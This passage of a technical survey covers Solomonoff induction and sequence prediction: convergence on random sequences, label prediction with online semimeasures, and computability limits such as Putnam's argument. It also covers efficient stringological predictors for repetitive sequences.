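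A textbook stated that M converges on all of these sequences. Hutter (2003), in *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal a Priori Probability*, asked whether this was true, and Hutter and Muchnik later found an error in the proof. They then constructed a universal semimeasure that does not converge on a certain random sequence α when the source is a fair coin.

They build α one bit at a time. The n-th bit is 0 if M assigns at most 2^(−n) to the earlier bits followed by 0, and 1 otherwise. M therefore never assigns more than 2^(−n) to the first n bits of α, which makes α random for the fair coin. No program can compute α, but as a program's estimates of M rise, its estimates of α, read as a binary number, never fall.

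Now let Q spread its probability evenly over the numbers below α. A program can approximate Q from below, because each higher estimate of α only adds numbers to the range. Suppose the bits so far match the beginning of α, and the next bit of α is 0. Every number with the same beginning followed by a 1 is greater than α, so Q gives probability 1 to the next bit being 0, while the fair coin gives it one half.

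The mixture of 8/9 Q and 1/9 M is universal, although Q alone is not. Hutter and Muchnik show that this mixture gives 0 a probability of at least 2/3 whenever α has a 0 followed by a 1. In a sequence that is random for the fair coin, this pattern occurs at about a quarter of all positions, so the mixture's probabilities do not converge to one half.

The limit on logarithmic regret still holds on α. The mixture's total loss can't exceed the fair-coin predictor's by more than a constant, and because α is random, it can't be lower by more than a constant either. Losses in other rounds offset whatever the mixture gains by being too confident of some zeros.

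Lattimore and Hutter (2013) prove in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff’s Mixture* that every universal mixture fails to converge on some random sequence. They leave open whether there is a universal semimeasure, not itself a mixture, that converges on every random sequence. Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, extends the failure result from fair coins to other computable sources that satisfy a boundedness condition.

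Because these failures have probability 0, they do not contradict Solomonoff's theorem. They also disappear under a stricter definition, 2-randomness, which requires a sequence to also pass tests that use the answer to the halting problem. Lattimore and Hutter cite a proof that M converges on every 2-random sequence. The sequence α is not 2-random, because anyone who could tell which programs halt could compute it.

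Some predictors that are not universal do converge on every Martin-Löf random sequence. Hutter and Muchnik construct one, and *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences* (Milovanov, 2020) gives a simpler method. In each round the learner chooses the computable measure Q with the lowest value of 3K(Q) − log₂ Q(x), where K(Q) is the description length of Q and x is the data so far, and predicts with Q alone. Because of the first term, only finitely many measures can ever score as low as the true source. If the data are not random for one of these, its second term eventually becomes too large and the learner drops it. The predictions of the remaining measures converge to those of the true source.

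The drawback is a much higher bound on the expected sum of squared errors. The bound is proportional to k · 2^(1.5k), which for k = 100 is about 10⁴⁷, compared with 35 in Solomonoff's theorem. The exponential factor comes from the number of measures the learner might use. Milovanov knows of no random sequence that makes the learner use so many, so the actual sum may be far lower than the bound.

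## Learning a function from labelled inputs

In many problems the learner has to predict only part of the data. In Littlestone's prediction game, for example, it receives the inputs x₁, x₂, … and predicts only their labels f(x₁), f(x₂), …. Here the target f can be any classifier, meaning a computable function that labels every input 0 or 1. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour films by their video files. The labels should follow a fairly simple rule, even though the films themselves do not.

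Solomonoff induction can treat learning a function from labelled inputs as sequence prediction. The learner writes the inputs and labels in one sequence, x₁ f(x₁) x₂ f(x₂) …, using a self-delimiting code for the inputs so that it can tell where each label begins. M assigns a probability to every bit, but the learner uses only those for the labels. However, on some input sequences, a learner that guesses each label at random with M's probabilities makes infinitely many errors, even though every label is 0.

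### What the sequence bound charges for

The mistake bound for computable sequences depends on the length of a program that prints the whole sequence, inputs as well as labels. If the inputs are incomputable, no such program exists and the bound does not apply.

If a computable random source produces the inputs, the relative-entropy argument from the last section still limits the expected number of wrong labels to k ln 2 + O(1), but k is then the description length of the source and the classifier together. If the classifier takes 1,000 bits and the source of the films takes a billion, the limit is about 693 million errors, compared with about 693 for the classifier alone. Bauwens and Kuznetsov add that it isn't clear what a realistic probability distribution over films would be.

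A mixture of two hypotheses shows that complicated inputs can also cause real errors. Each hypothesis covers inputs and labels together, and each input is a single bit.

- The first has weight 1/2. It treats the inputs as fair coin tosses and gives every input the label 0.
- The second has weight 1/1,000. It predicts that the first ten inputs are all 1, and that their labels are 0 nine times and then 1.

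Suppose the first ten inputs are all 1 and the first nine labels are 0. The first hypothesis gave these inputs a probability of 1/1,024, so its remaining weight is 1/2,048. The second hypothesis predicted everything correctly and still has weight 1/1,000. The mixture therefore gives the tenth label a 67% chance of being 1. If the label is 0, the learner has made a mistake because the second hypothesis was better at predicting the inputs, even though the learner only needs to predict the labels.

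### Simple patterns in incomputable sequences

In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) asked whether M can learn to predict the even bits in a simpler version of this problem, where each even bit repeats the bit before it and the odd bits are incomputable. M(xb)/M(x) does not always tend to 1 for the correct even bit b. At some points in such a sequence, programs that stop printing hold a large share of M's weight.

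Normalisation removes this problem. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane consider any computable rule that, given the bits so far, either predicts the next bit or abstains. If the rule is right whenever it predicts, and predicts infinitely often, then the probability that normalised M assigns to the wrong bit tends to zero on the bits the rule predicts. From here on, M's probabilities are normalised unless stated otherwise.

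The proof modifies each program that contradicts the rule so that it prints a finite string ending at the first bit that contradicts the rule, then stops. The modified programs that print a string x have total weight at most a constant times 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that prints exactly x and then stops. Changing the last bit of x changes K(x) by at most a constant, so the error probability is at most a constant times 2^(−K(x))/M(x), where x is now the data up to and including the correct bit.

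This ratio is small because printing exactly x takes more information than printing something that begins with x. If x is a run of n zeros, M(x) stays above a fixed positive number however large n is, while a program that prints exactly n zeros must also encode n. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane relied on an unpublished 2010 proof by Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky that the ratio tends to zero along every infinite sequence.

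The rule has to indicate when it abstains. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane suspect that the theorem fails for rules that may run forever instead. For example, given a list of programs, such a rule could predict 1 for each program that halts and run forever on the others.

The theorem implies that a learner predicting the more likely bit makes only finitely many mistakes on the bits the rule fixes. But it doesn't give the number of mistakes, which might depend on the other bits. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane asked whether the error probabilities have a finite sum, with a bound proportional to the rule's description length.

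### How the errors add up

Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that the sum of the error probabilities can be infinite, even for the classifier that labels every input 0. For some sequence of inputs, there are infinitely many N for which the error probabilities in the first N rounds add up to at least a constant times log N / log log N. This bound grows very slowly, increasing by a factor of only about 1.6 from a million rounds to a trillion.

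The sum becomes finite if each error probability is raised to a fixed power γ greater than 1, such as 2. If a k-bit program can check whether a string fits the pattern, the sum over all the bits the pattern fixes is at most a constant times k^(2γ) · 2^(γk).

Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove a much lower bound for classifiers whose programs run within a fixed computable time limit. The sum over all labels is at most a constant times k^(1+γ) · (log k)^(2γ). With k = 100 and γ = 2, ignoring constants, the formula for general patterns gives about 10⁶⁸ and the one for classifiers gives about two billion. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a polynomial bound also holds for general patterns.

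A learner that predicts the likelier label makes a mistake only if its error probability is at least 1/2. Each mistake therefore adds at least 2^(−γ) to the sum of the γ-th powers of the error probabilities, so the number of mistakes is at most 2^γ times the bound on that sum. This mistake bound is non-uniform because it depends on the length of the program but not on the inputs.

A learner that guesses at random makes infinitely many errors with probability 1 if its error probabilities have an infinite sum, although the errors become rarer. For a fixed pattern, the expected number of errors on the pattern's bits among the first N bits of the sequence is at most of order (log N)² (log log N)².

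### The game behind the proofs

The proofs use a game between two players, Alice and Bob. Andreev and Kumok (2014) introduced this game in *The sum 2^(KM(x)−K(x)) over all prefixes …* to study the ratio 2^(−K(x))/M(x). They showed that although the ratio tends to zero along every sequence, its sum is infinite along some sequences.

To see how the game relates to prediction, let each input be one bit and every correct label 0, and let x be the string of inputs so far. The learner's error probability is w(x)/B(x), where

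- w(x) is the probability of seeing the inputs x with label 0 every time except the last, when the label is 1, and
- B(x) is the probability of seeing the inputs x with label 0 every time except the last, when the label may be 0 or 1.

Alice assigns a weight w(x) to each string x, and Bob assigns a number B(x). They take turns and may only raise their numbers. Alice's weights may add up to at most 1 over all strings. Bob's number for the empty string may be at most 1, and B(x0) + B(x1) may not exceed B(x) for any x. Alice wins if, after one of Bob's moves, the ratios w(x)/B(x) along some branch add up to more than a number s fixed in advance.

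Take s = 1. Alice first puts weight 1/4 on the string 0 and 1/4 on the string 00, which leaves her 1/2. Bob has to send enough flow through both strings to keep their two ratios from adding up to more than 1. How he should do this depends on where Alice puts the rest of her weight:

| Alice's remaining 1/2 goes to | Flow Bob needs through 0 | through 00 | through 01 | through 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
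| 01 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Either choice of flows keeps every branch at exactly 1, so Bob would survive if he knew Alice's plan, but he has to move first. To keep both options open, he could send at most 1/2 through 0 and at most 1/3 through 00. The ratios would then be at least 1/2 and 3/4, which is too much.

Alice therefore waits for Bob's reply. If he sends less than 1/2 through 0, both ratios exceed 1/2 and she has won. If he sends more than 1/2, less than 1/2 remains for the string 1, so she puts her last 1/2 there and wins. If he sends exactly 1/2 through 0, he must send all of it on to 00. Alice then puts her 1/2 on 01. Even if Bob raises the flow through 0 from 1/2 to 1, at most 1/2 can reach 01, and the sum on that branch is at least 1/4 + 1 = 5/4.

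Alice can force any sum by repeating this idea. Suppose she has a strategy that forces a sum above s. She puts a small weight on 0 and divides most of the rest into portions, using each in turn to play the old strategy on a different continuation of 0. The weight she has left serves as a threat, because if Bob responds by sending too much flow through 0, she uses all of it to play the old strategy on the continuations of 1. Starting from s = 1, Bauwens and Kuznetsov's version adds 1/16 to the sum with six more bits of input. The gains shrink exponentially as s grows, so their lower bound grows only about as fast as log N.

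A strategy for Alice gives a lower bound on M's errors when Bob's moves are the increasing approximations to M that a program computes from below. Since Alice's strategy is computable, her weights define a semimeasure that a program can also approximate from below. M gives every string at least a constant fraction of the probability that this semimeasure gives it. M's probabilities for the wrong labels are therefore at least a constant times Alice's weights, and the error probabilities on the branch where she wins sum to infinity.

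For the upper bounds, M takes Alice's role, and Bob needs a winning strategy. For every i, he can ensure that fewer than i(i + 1)2ⁱ strings on any branch have a ratio above 2^(−i). The strings with ratios between 2^(−i) and twice that may then contribute up to about 2i(i + 1) to the sum, a bound that diverges when summed over all i. With squared ratios, they contribute less than 4i(i + 1)/2ⁱ, and the total over all i is less than 32. A small adjustment to the strategy handles ratios above 1. The same strategy also shows that Andreev and Kumok's ratio tends to zero along every sequence, the result for which Bauwens and Kuznetsov could find no published proof.

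Bob's flow is a semimeasure designed for one pattern. If its description is k bits long, M may be smaller than the flow by a factor of about 2ᵏ, so M's error probability may be 2ᵏ times the ratio in the game. The proof of the k ln 2 bound takes the logarithm of this factor, so it adds only k ln 2.

For classifiers, Bob avoids most of this factor by playing against all programs of up to k bits at once. Describing his strategy then takes only the bits needed to specify k roughly. The time limit makes this possible, because Bob can replace any program that exceeds it with one that gives a fixed answer. He also has to combine about 2ᵏ patterns without dividing his flow equally among them. He does this with only k groups, formed by following the halving algorithm, which always chooses the label that most of the remaining classifiers give.

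### A mixture without probabilities for inputs

The learner can avoid these difficulties with a mixture that predicts only labels. Chernov, Shen and colleagues, in *On-line probability, complexity and randomness*, study processes in which only some events have probabilities, while for the others one knows only what is possible. Bauwens and Kuznetsov apply their definition to classification. An online semimeasure P gives a non-negative number to every list x₁, b₁, x₂, b₂, … of inputs and labels, such that

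- P is at most 1 for the empty list,
- adding an input to the list leaves P unchanged, and
- P of a list that ends in an input is at least the sum of P for its two continuations, with label 0 and with label 1.

The second condition distinguishes P from M, whose value falls with every input to which it gave a conditional probability below 1. Among the online semimeasures that a program can approximate from below, one is the largest up to a constant factor, and it is called M_on.

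To bound its errors, we give each self-delimiting program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ). For a list of labelled inputs, let P be the total weight of the programs that compute every label correctly. A program that runs forever on any of the inputs does not count. P is an online semimeasure, and if f has description length k, then P is at least 2^(−k) on any list labelled by f. M_on is therefore at least 2^(−(k+c)) on the same list, where c does not depend on f or the inputs.

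Let pₙ be the probability of the correct label in round n, which is M_on of the list with that label divided by M_on of the list without it. As in the proof for random guesses with M, Σ(1 − pₙ) is at most ln(1/(p₁p₂p₃…)). Each numerator in the product again cancels the next denominator, because the two lists differ only by one more input, and adding an input leaves M_on unchanged. The product therefore equals M_on of the whole list divided by M_on of the empty list, which is at least 2^(−(k+c)). So the error probabilities add up to at most (k + c) ln 2, or k ln 2 + O(1).

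Here k is the description length of f alone. The bound holds for every sequence of inputs, including incomputable ones and those an opponent chooses after seeing the learner's earlier guesses. It needs no time limit on f and no normalisation. For the 1,000-bit film classifier, the expected number of errors is at most about 693 plus a constant, however complicated the films are.

The halving argument also applies here. If the learner predicts the more likely label, each mistake at least halves M_on, and inputs don't change it, so the learner makes at most k + O(1) mistakes.

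The cancellation fails with ordinary M because, between one label and the next, M is multiplied by the probability it gives to the new input. The label errors then depend on the difference between M's log loss on the whole sequence and its log loss on the inputs, and both losses may grow without limit.

Even when program lengths replace probabilities, the lengths for predicting separate parts of a string do not simply add up to the length for the whole. Bauwens (2013), in *Asymmetry of the Kolmogorov complexity of online predicting odd and even bits*, compares the shortest program that prints a whole string with the shortest programs that compute its odd bits and its even bits, each bit from the bits before it. For some strings, the odd-bit and even-bit programs together are nearly twice as long as the program that prints the whole string.

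In the example with two hypotheses, the online version leaves the weights at 1/2 and 1/1,000 after ten inputs and nine labels, so it gives the wrong label a probability of 0.2% instead of 67%.

Solomonoff had described a similar mixture in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*. The data are pairs of questions and answers, such as descriptions of mushrooms and whether they are edible. One method assigns probabilities to whole pairs. The other method mixes rules that give the probability of an answer to a given question. Solomonoff noted that the first method also looks for regularities among the questions, which the learner does not use.

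For the second method, Solomonoff shows that the expected sum of squared errors in the predicted probabilities is at most k ln 2, where k is the description length of the rule for answering all the questions that come up. This bound also covers random answers and answers longer than one bit. A learner that has answered many questions about algebra may do badly when the questions turn to linguistics, because a rule that covers both subjects has a longer description, which makes k larger.

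### The sunrise example

Bauwens and Kuznetsov illustrate their result with the old question of how likely the sun is to rise every day from now on, given that it has risen N times. If a 0 stands for each sunrise and there are no other data, this probability under M tends to 1 as N grows. The probability M assigns to N zeros in a row can only fall as N grows, but it stays above a positive limit. For large N it is close to that limit, so little probability remains for a later failure.

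Suppose that an unrelated bit arrives before each sunrise. The sunrises are then the labels of a classifier that always answers 0. For some sequences of these extra bits, the probabilities that M assigns each day to the sun not rising have an infinite sum. The product of M's probabilities of a sunrise on every future day, each given the extra bits up to that day, is therefore 0, no matter how many sunrises have already occurred.

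The sun can be certain to fail to rise eventually even though the risk on any single day tends to zero. If the probability of failure on day n were 1/n, then after a million days the next sunrise would be almost certain, but the chance of a sunrise every day from then to day 100 million would be only about 1%, and over all future days it would be 0. If the probability were 1/n², the chance of a sunrise on every day after the first million would be about 99.9999%.

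Bauwens and Kuznetsov imagine two people who reason with M. The first sees only the sunrises and some random information. The second also has a black box that produces information every day, with no claimed connection to the rest of the world. Over time, the second person may come to expect that the sun will fail to rise some day, while the first firmly believes that it will always rise. Both still consider a failure tomorrow very unlikely.

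They have reservations about this reading. The result 0 comes from probabilities that use each extra bit as it arrives. To hold the expectation in advance, the second person would have to believe in one particular sequence of future bits, for example because they are pessimistic and convinced that the box will produce whatever causes the most fear. All such sequences are also incomputable, and any computable random source has probability 0 of producing one, so an ordinary box would not have this effect.

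Their remaining reservation is that the second person should use M_on, because the example makes clear which bits need predicting. With M_on, the daily probabilities of failure have a finite sum whatever the box produces, and the probability of a sunrise on every future day tends to 1.

### Deciding what to predict

The designer of a learner must choose what it will predict before defining the mixture. Anything the learner will only observe should be an input, with no probability assigned to it. A mixture over both inputs and labels has a weaker guarantee for the labels, because its hypotheses' weights also depend on how well they predict the inputs.

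Inputs and labels cannot always be separated. Bauwens and Kuznetsov mention a person who worries about several catastrophes, each defined by a different and possibly overlapping part of the data. What counts as a catastrophe may depend on earlier observations. The same bit is then an input for one question and a label for another, and the person needs consistent probabilities for all the questions. The online definition does not cover this case.

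Another approach, described in the forum post *Subsequence Induction (draft)*, is to let each hypothesis, a program with limited running time, choose which bits to predict. When a program abstains, the algorithm treats it as if it had given the same probability as the whole mixture, so its share of the weight does not change. A program that can predict only the labels could therefore abstain on the inputs without losing weight. The draft omits the proof, and its author says that the algorithm works only in a very limited domain.

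The same choice arises for agents. AIXI's mixture gives probabilities to observations and rewards but treats the agent's actions as inputs. Hutter lists as an open problem the alternative of giving actions universal probabilities too, and then conditioning on them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, investigate this joint version because AIXI's usual mixture assumes that the agent stands outside its environment and that nothing there can alter its policy. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), they present the joint version to show its failures, one of which is that the agent does not learn some sequences that an adversary chooses.

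## What it costs to compute such a predictor

The bounds for M and M_on count errors but not the computation needed to make the predictions. No program can compute M's predictions, and no computable predictor makes only finitely many errors on every computable sequence.

### Putnam's argument against Carnap

The proof constructs a sequence by reversing every prediction, as in the sequence on which M's learner is always wrong. If the predictor is a program that always answers, another program can run it on the bits so far and print the opposite of its guess as the next bit. The resulting sequence is computable, and the predictor gets every bit wrong.

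One learner in the first section guesses 0 in round 1 and then always guesses the opposite of the last bit. Its opposite sequence is 1 1 1 1 …, which almost any other learner would predict. A better predictor has a less obvious opposite sequence, but that sequence is never much more complicated than the predictor itself. If the predictor's program has K bits, the sequence has a description of K + c bits, where c is the length of the instruction to run the predictor and reverse its guesses. M therefore makes at most about K mistakes on that sequence.

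The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in a 1963 critique of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. According to Sterkenburg, Putnam took Carnap to be looking for a universal formal method of inductive inference and wanted to show that the search was hopeless. Putnam required that such a method eventually detect every computable pattern, since it is meant to reconstruct our own inductive practices. He also required it to be computable, since otherwise it hardly counts as a method. The opposite-bit argument shows that nothing satisfies both conditions. Putnam's own proof, modelled on one of Gödel's, was more complicated.

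A weighted mixture of all computable probability measures satisfies the first condition, because there are only countably many of these measures and so each can have a positive weight. But the mixture fails the second condition, as Solomonoff noted in 1964.

### What a program can find out about M

Levin's version of the theory uses a larger class, the semimeasures that a program can approximate from below. A program can list all of them, and their mixture M is one of them. The opposite-bit argument therefore no longer excludes the mixture from its own class. But a learner predicts with the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and no program can approximate this ratio from below for all data x.

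The ratio is difficult to estimate because both its parts keep rising. Suppose the programs run so far give a total of 0.30 for x and 0.24 for x1, so the estimated probability that 1 comes next is 80%. If programs with a total weight of 0.30 then turn out to print x followed by 0, the total for x rises to 0.60 and the estimate falls to 40%, though programs found later could raise it again.

Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no other method of computing the ratio from below works either. Suppose a program could produce rising lower limits for the probability that the next bit is 1, and that these limits came arbitrarily close to the true value. One could then build a sequence as follows:

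1. Run the program in parallel on no data, on 1, on 11, on 111 and so on, until some lower limit exceeds 1/2. This must happen, because M's probability of another 1 tends to 1 as the ones continue.
2. Write down that many ones, followed by a single 0.
3. Do the same with the data written so far, followed by no ones, one 1, two ones and so on. Add the block of ones that this search finds and another 0, and repeat forever.

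The resulting sequence consists of blocks of ones separated by single zeros. Just before each 0, M assigns a probability above 1/2 to a 1, so a learner that predicts the more likely bit is wrong at every 0. But the sequence is computable, so that learner can make only finitely many mistakes on it. This is a contradiction, so the program does not exist.

The construction needs lower limits because a lower limit that has passed 1/2 can never fall back below it. An ordinary estimate might, so nobody could tell when it was safe to write the 0. The first proof of the result, in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, used incomputable sequences in which every even bit repeats the bit before it.

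M's predictions are computable only in the limit. A program can produce a series of estimates that converges to the right probability, but it never knows how close it has come. This resembles identification in the limit, where the learner cannot recognise its last change of mind. The same paper also places two variants of M:

| Mixture | Its value for data x | Its predictions |
|---|---|---|
| M | computable from below | computable in the limit |
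| Normalised M | computable in the limit | computable in the limit |
| M without the programs that stop printing | not computable in the limit, on some universal machines | not computable in the limit, on some universal machines |

Removing the programs that stop printing makes the problem harder, because no general procedure can identify them.

Even if we accept limit-computable predictors as legitimate methods, none of them is universal. Sterkenburg points out that the opposite-bit argument also applies to programs that can look up which programs halt. Every limit-computable predictor therefore fails on some limit-computable sequence, and the same is true at every higher level of computability.

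### Queries and errors on an enumerated class

On an enumerated class, a computable learner can make only finitely many errors on each function, because the sequence that contradicts each of its predictions lies outside the class. The computation it needs grows steeply as the error bound approaches log₂ n.

The number of functions the learner must consult rises steeply as it makes more mistakes, and the rate depends on the weights. With the weights 1/(n(n + 1)) from the section on voting, the learner must consult 1,024 functions to reach the precision it needs at its fifth mistake. That section's other weights, 0.7/(n(1 + log₂ n)²), allow fewer mistakes on functions far down the list, but they shrink so slowly that the same precision requires about 2⁴⁹⁶ functions, a number with 150 digits.

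Kārlis Podnieks proved in 1977 that no cleverer method avoids this cost. In the setting that Freivalds and colleagues describe, the learner knows the class only as a table, in which row i and column j hold the value of function i at input j. It has to work for every such table. Each time it looks up an entry, it makes a query, and after seeing the values f(0) to f(m) it may make at most h(m) queries before it predicts f(m + 1). The function h must grow at least exponentially and at most doubly exponentially. For every such learner, some computable table has infinitely many rows n on which the learner makes more than

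log₂ n + h⁻¹(n) − O(1)

errors, where h⁻¹(n) is roughly the first round in which the learner may make n queries.

To prove this, Podnieks has an opponent fill in the table while the learner runs. Whenever the learner queries an empty entry, the opponent writes 0. When the learner predicts, the opponent makes the opposite value correct and writes it into the empty entries for that round in all rows that still agree with the earlier answers. After m rounds the learner has been wrong nearly every time, but it has made so few queries that a fixed fraction of the first h(m) rows still agree with nearly all the answers. The opponent then gives these rows every possible combination of later values, which forces about log₂ h(m) more errors on one of them. With n close to h(m), the two error counts add up to h⁻¹(n) + log₂ n.

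Podnieks also found a learner that comes close to this limit. After m values, it predicts by a weighted vote among roughly the first h(m)/(m + 2) functions. It makes at most about h⁻¹(n) errors before function n is included in the vote, and about log₂ n afterwards. The table shows the trade-off for function number 2¹⁰⁰⁰, leaving out smaller terms.

| Queries allowed after m values | Queries for m = 10 | Errors on function 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
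|---|---|---|
| 2^m | 1,024 | 2,000 |
| 2^(4m) | about 1 trillion | 1,250 |
| m^m | 10 billion | 1,140 |
| 2^(2^m) | about 10³⁰⁸ | 1,010 |

If the number of queries grows more slowly than every exponential function, the learner cannot guarantee that its errors stay within a constant multiple of log₂ n. To guarantee at most log₂ n + O(log log n) errors, it needs a doubly exponential number of queries, of order 2^(2^(cm)) for some positive c. The method behind the log₂ n theorem needs this many queries on some tables.

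The number of queries is only a rough lower limit on the running time, since the learner also has to compute the entries and add up the weights. But Podnieks's theorem is about learners that must work for any table. A learner that uses the structure of its class can do much better, as Winnow does for functions that depend on only a few attributes.

### A vote among automata

The weighted vote for finite automata has a low error bound, about k log₂ k for k states and two input letters, and it works by search.

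Freivalds and colleagues describe a learner that lists automaton graphs, which show the states and the transitions between them but not the output letters. It gives the i-th graph a weight proportional to 1/(i(log₂(i + 1))²). The learner follows the inputs through every graph and writes each observed output on the transition just taken. When the inputs lead back to a labelled transition, the graph votes for the letter written there. The learner predicts the letter with the most total weight, removes the graphs that voted wrongly, and shares their weight among those that voted correctly.

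At each mistake, either the graph of the target automaton had no label for the current transition and now gets one, which can happen at most 2k times, or it voted correctly and its weight at least doubles. If the graph starts with weight p, there are therefore at most 2k + log₂(1/p) mistakes.

The leading term comes from the number of graphs. Each of the 2k transitions can lead to any of k states, so there are k^(2k) transition tables, and writing one down takes 2k log₂ k bits. The names of the states don't matter, and ignoring them saves about k log₂ k bits, which leaves k log₂ k. The smaller terms still matter for small automata. With ten states, the full bound is roughly 80 mistakes, more than twice the leading term.

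The predictor takes a lot of computation because the list of graphs is so long. With ten states there are 10²⁰ transition tables, and trillions of different graphs remain after the learner discards duplicates. Barzdiņš, who proved the error bound in 1974, showed that the vote becomes computable if the learner considers only a finite part of the list at a time, but that part still has to extend as far as the target's graph.

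### Predicting repetitive sequences efficiently

Four papers from 2026 look for classes on which a learner can both make few errors and run in feasible time. Vanessa Kosoy wrote the first three, which draw on stringology, the study of algorithms on strings of symbols. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) replaces description length with measures of complexity that a program can work with. If the first n symbols have complexity s, the learner should make no more mistakes than s times a power of log n. Its memory should be bounded by a polynomial in s and log n, and its time per round by a polynomial in the size of that memory.

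Kosoy proves that some learner meets the first requirement if and only if the logarithm of the number of strings of length n and complexity at most s is at most s, up to powers of log n. The learner in the proof takes a vote among all these strings, and there can be exponentially many of them, so finding a fast learner requires a separate argument for each measure.

The simplest measure is the number of states an automaton needs to compute the symbol in round t from the digits of t. In the Thue–Morse sequence 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 …, with rounds counted from 0, the symbol is 1 if the binary form of t contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Two states are enough because the automaton only has to switch state each time it reads a 1.

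This problem is easier than predicting an automaton with arbitrary inputs, because the inputs come in a fixed order. If the automaton reads each position's binary digits from the leading digit, then all positions in a block of length 2^j, starting at a multiple of 2^j, share their leading digits. The automaton is in the same state after reading those shared digits, and that state determines the whole block, so an automaton with s states produces at most s different blocks of each such length. Kosoy's learner stores every new block as a pair of shorter ones and predicts by a vote among the stored blocks that fit. For the first million symbols of the Thue–Morse sequence, it needs only two blocks for each of about 20 lengths.

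The automaton measure depends heavily on the base in which positions are written. Kosoy's second measure avoids this by using LZ77, a data compression method that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1977. LZ77 divides a string into factors, each of which is either a symbol that appears for the first time or the longest possible copy of a stretch that starts earlier in the string. The alternating sequence 1 0 1 0 1 0 … has three factors however long it gets: 1, 0, and a copy that begins from the first symbol and can overlap itself.

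The learner finds all earlier occurrences of the factor it is currently in and predicts the symbol that most often followed them. For example, if the current factor is 0 1, and it has occurred twelve times before, followed eight times by 0 and four times by 1, the learner predicts 0. If the next symbol is 1, the factor becomes 0 1 1, which has four earlier occurrences. When the factor has no earlier occurrences, a new factor begins.

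Each factor starts with fewer than n voters, and every mistake removes at least half of those remaining. If the factor has two or more symbols, at least one voter survives to the end, because the factor is a copy. The learner therefore makes at most log₂ n mistakes within a factor, plus one on its first symbol, or at most s(1 + log₂ n) mistakes over s factors.

The Fibonacci word 0 1 0 0 1 0 1 0 … is built in stages. The first two are 0 and 0 1, and each later stage joins the previous two. Its first million symbols split into 29 factors, so the learner makes at most 580 mistakes. For each factor, the learner stores only a length and the position of an earlier copy, which takes about 1,200 bits in all, and it can count the votes without reconstructing the million symbols. An older predictor by Feder, Merhav and Gutman (1992) uses the related method LZ78. On such sequences, its regret bound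 is of order n/√(log n), only slightly less than n.

**Interleaving.** An automaton can also read the last digit of the position first. Positions that share their last digits are evenly spaced, so this order detects patterns that repeat at regular intervals. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, 2026) gives an efficient learner for automata that read in this order, then defines a more general measure, arithmetic repetition complexity. This is the smallest number of statements needed to determine the string. Each statement either gives one symbol or equates two evenly spaced series of symbols. For example, a statement might equate the symbols at positions 1, 4, 7 and 10 with those at 0, 3, 6 and 9. The measure is never larger than the number of LZ77 factors. Kosoy's learner for this measure runs in polynomial time, but its memory is not bounded in terms of s.

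The table compares the bounds, leaving out constant factors and treating the alphabet and the base as fixed.

| Measure s | Mistakes on n symbols | Memory in bits |
|---|---|---|
| States, leading digit first | s log(s + 1) (log n)² | s log(s + 1) log n |
| LZ77 factors | s log n | s log n |
| States, last digit first | s log(s + 1) log n | s (log n)² |
| Arithmetic repetition | s log n | polynomial in n |
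| Width of a layered zipline program | s log(s + 1) (log n)² | s (log n)^(q + 1) |

The last row concerns zipline programs, which build a string by interleaving shorter ones, so that 000 and 111 become 010101. In a layered program, all strings at the same depth combine the same number of parts, and q is how many different numbers of parts the program may use. Kosoy (2026), in *Stringological sequence prediction III*, shows that this restriction makes the memory requirement manageable again. If s grows no faster than a power of log n, the learner's total running time is close to proportional to n. It is an open question whether this efficiency requires giving up the broader measure.

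Nobody knows whether a polynomial-time learner with few mistakes exists for unrestricted zipline programs. The learner for arithmetic repetition would work if every short zipline program could be converted into an almost equally short list of statements. Kosoy showed that the list is longer than the program by a factor of at most order n^(1/3), where n is the number of symbols. Mayer (2026), in *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss*, lowers this bound to 2n^(1/4), which is about 63 for a million symbols, and proves that the exponent 1/4 is the best possible. AI agents found the proofs, and the proof checker Lean verified them. This conversion therefore cannot provide a learner with few mistakes, but a different learner might still succeed.

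None of these learners contradicts Putnam's argument. The LZ77 learner has an opposite sequence, on which it makes a million mistakes in a million rounds. Since it makes at most 20 mistakes per factor, the first million symbols of that sequence have at least 50,000 factors. LZ77 finds little to copy in the sequence, but M would make few mistakes on it because a short program prints it.

### Time-limited versions of M

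Another way to get a computable predictor is to keep M's definition but limit each program's running time. Suppose the learner counts only programs that print the first bit within T(1) steps, the second within T(2) steps and so on, for some computable function T such as T(i) = 1,000i². A program reads at most one bit of its input per step, so only finitely many programs matter in each round, and the learner can add up their weights.

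The halving argument still works with a time limit, so the learner makes at most ℓ mistakes if some ℓ-bit program prints every bit of the target on time. But the learner is now computable, so there is a computable sequence in which every bit is the opposite of the learner's prediction. No program can print every bit of this sequence on time, because the learner would then make only finitely many mistakes on it, and it is wrong in every round. A longer time limit may allow a program for this sequence, but the new learner will be wrong in every round on another sequence constructed the same way.

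Approximating M's predictions and stopping at some point leads to the same problem, because someone or something must decide in every round when the estimate is good enough. Sterkenburg notes that if a program makes this decision, the resulting predictor is computable and cannot be universal. If no program can make it, the predictor still can't be computed.

Supporters of the theory mostly treat M as an ideal. Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that algorithmic probability "can serve as a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems." Sterkenburg compares this with ideal epistemology, which studies norms that limited reasoners can approach but not satisfy. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* requires at minimum that such an ideal be computable in the limit, because otherwise an ordinary computer cannot approximate it. M's predictions meet this requirement.

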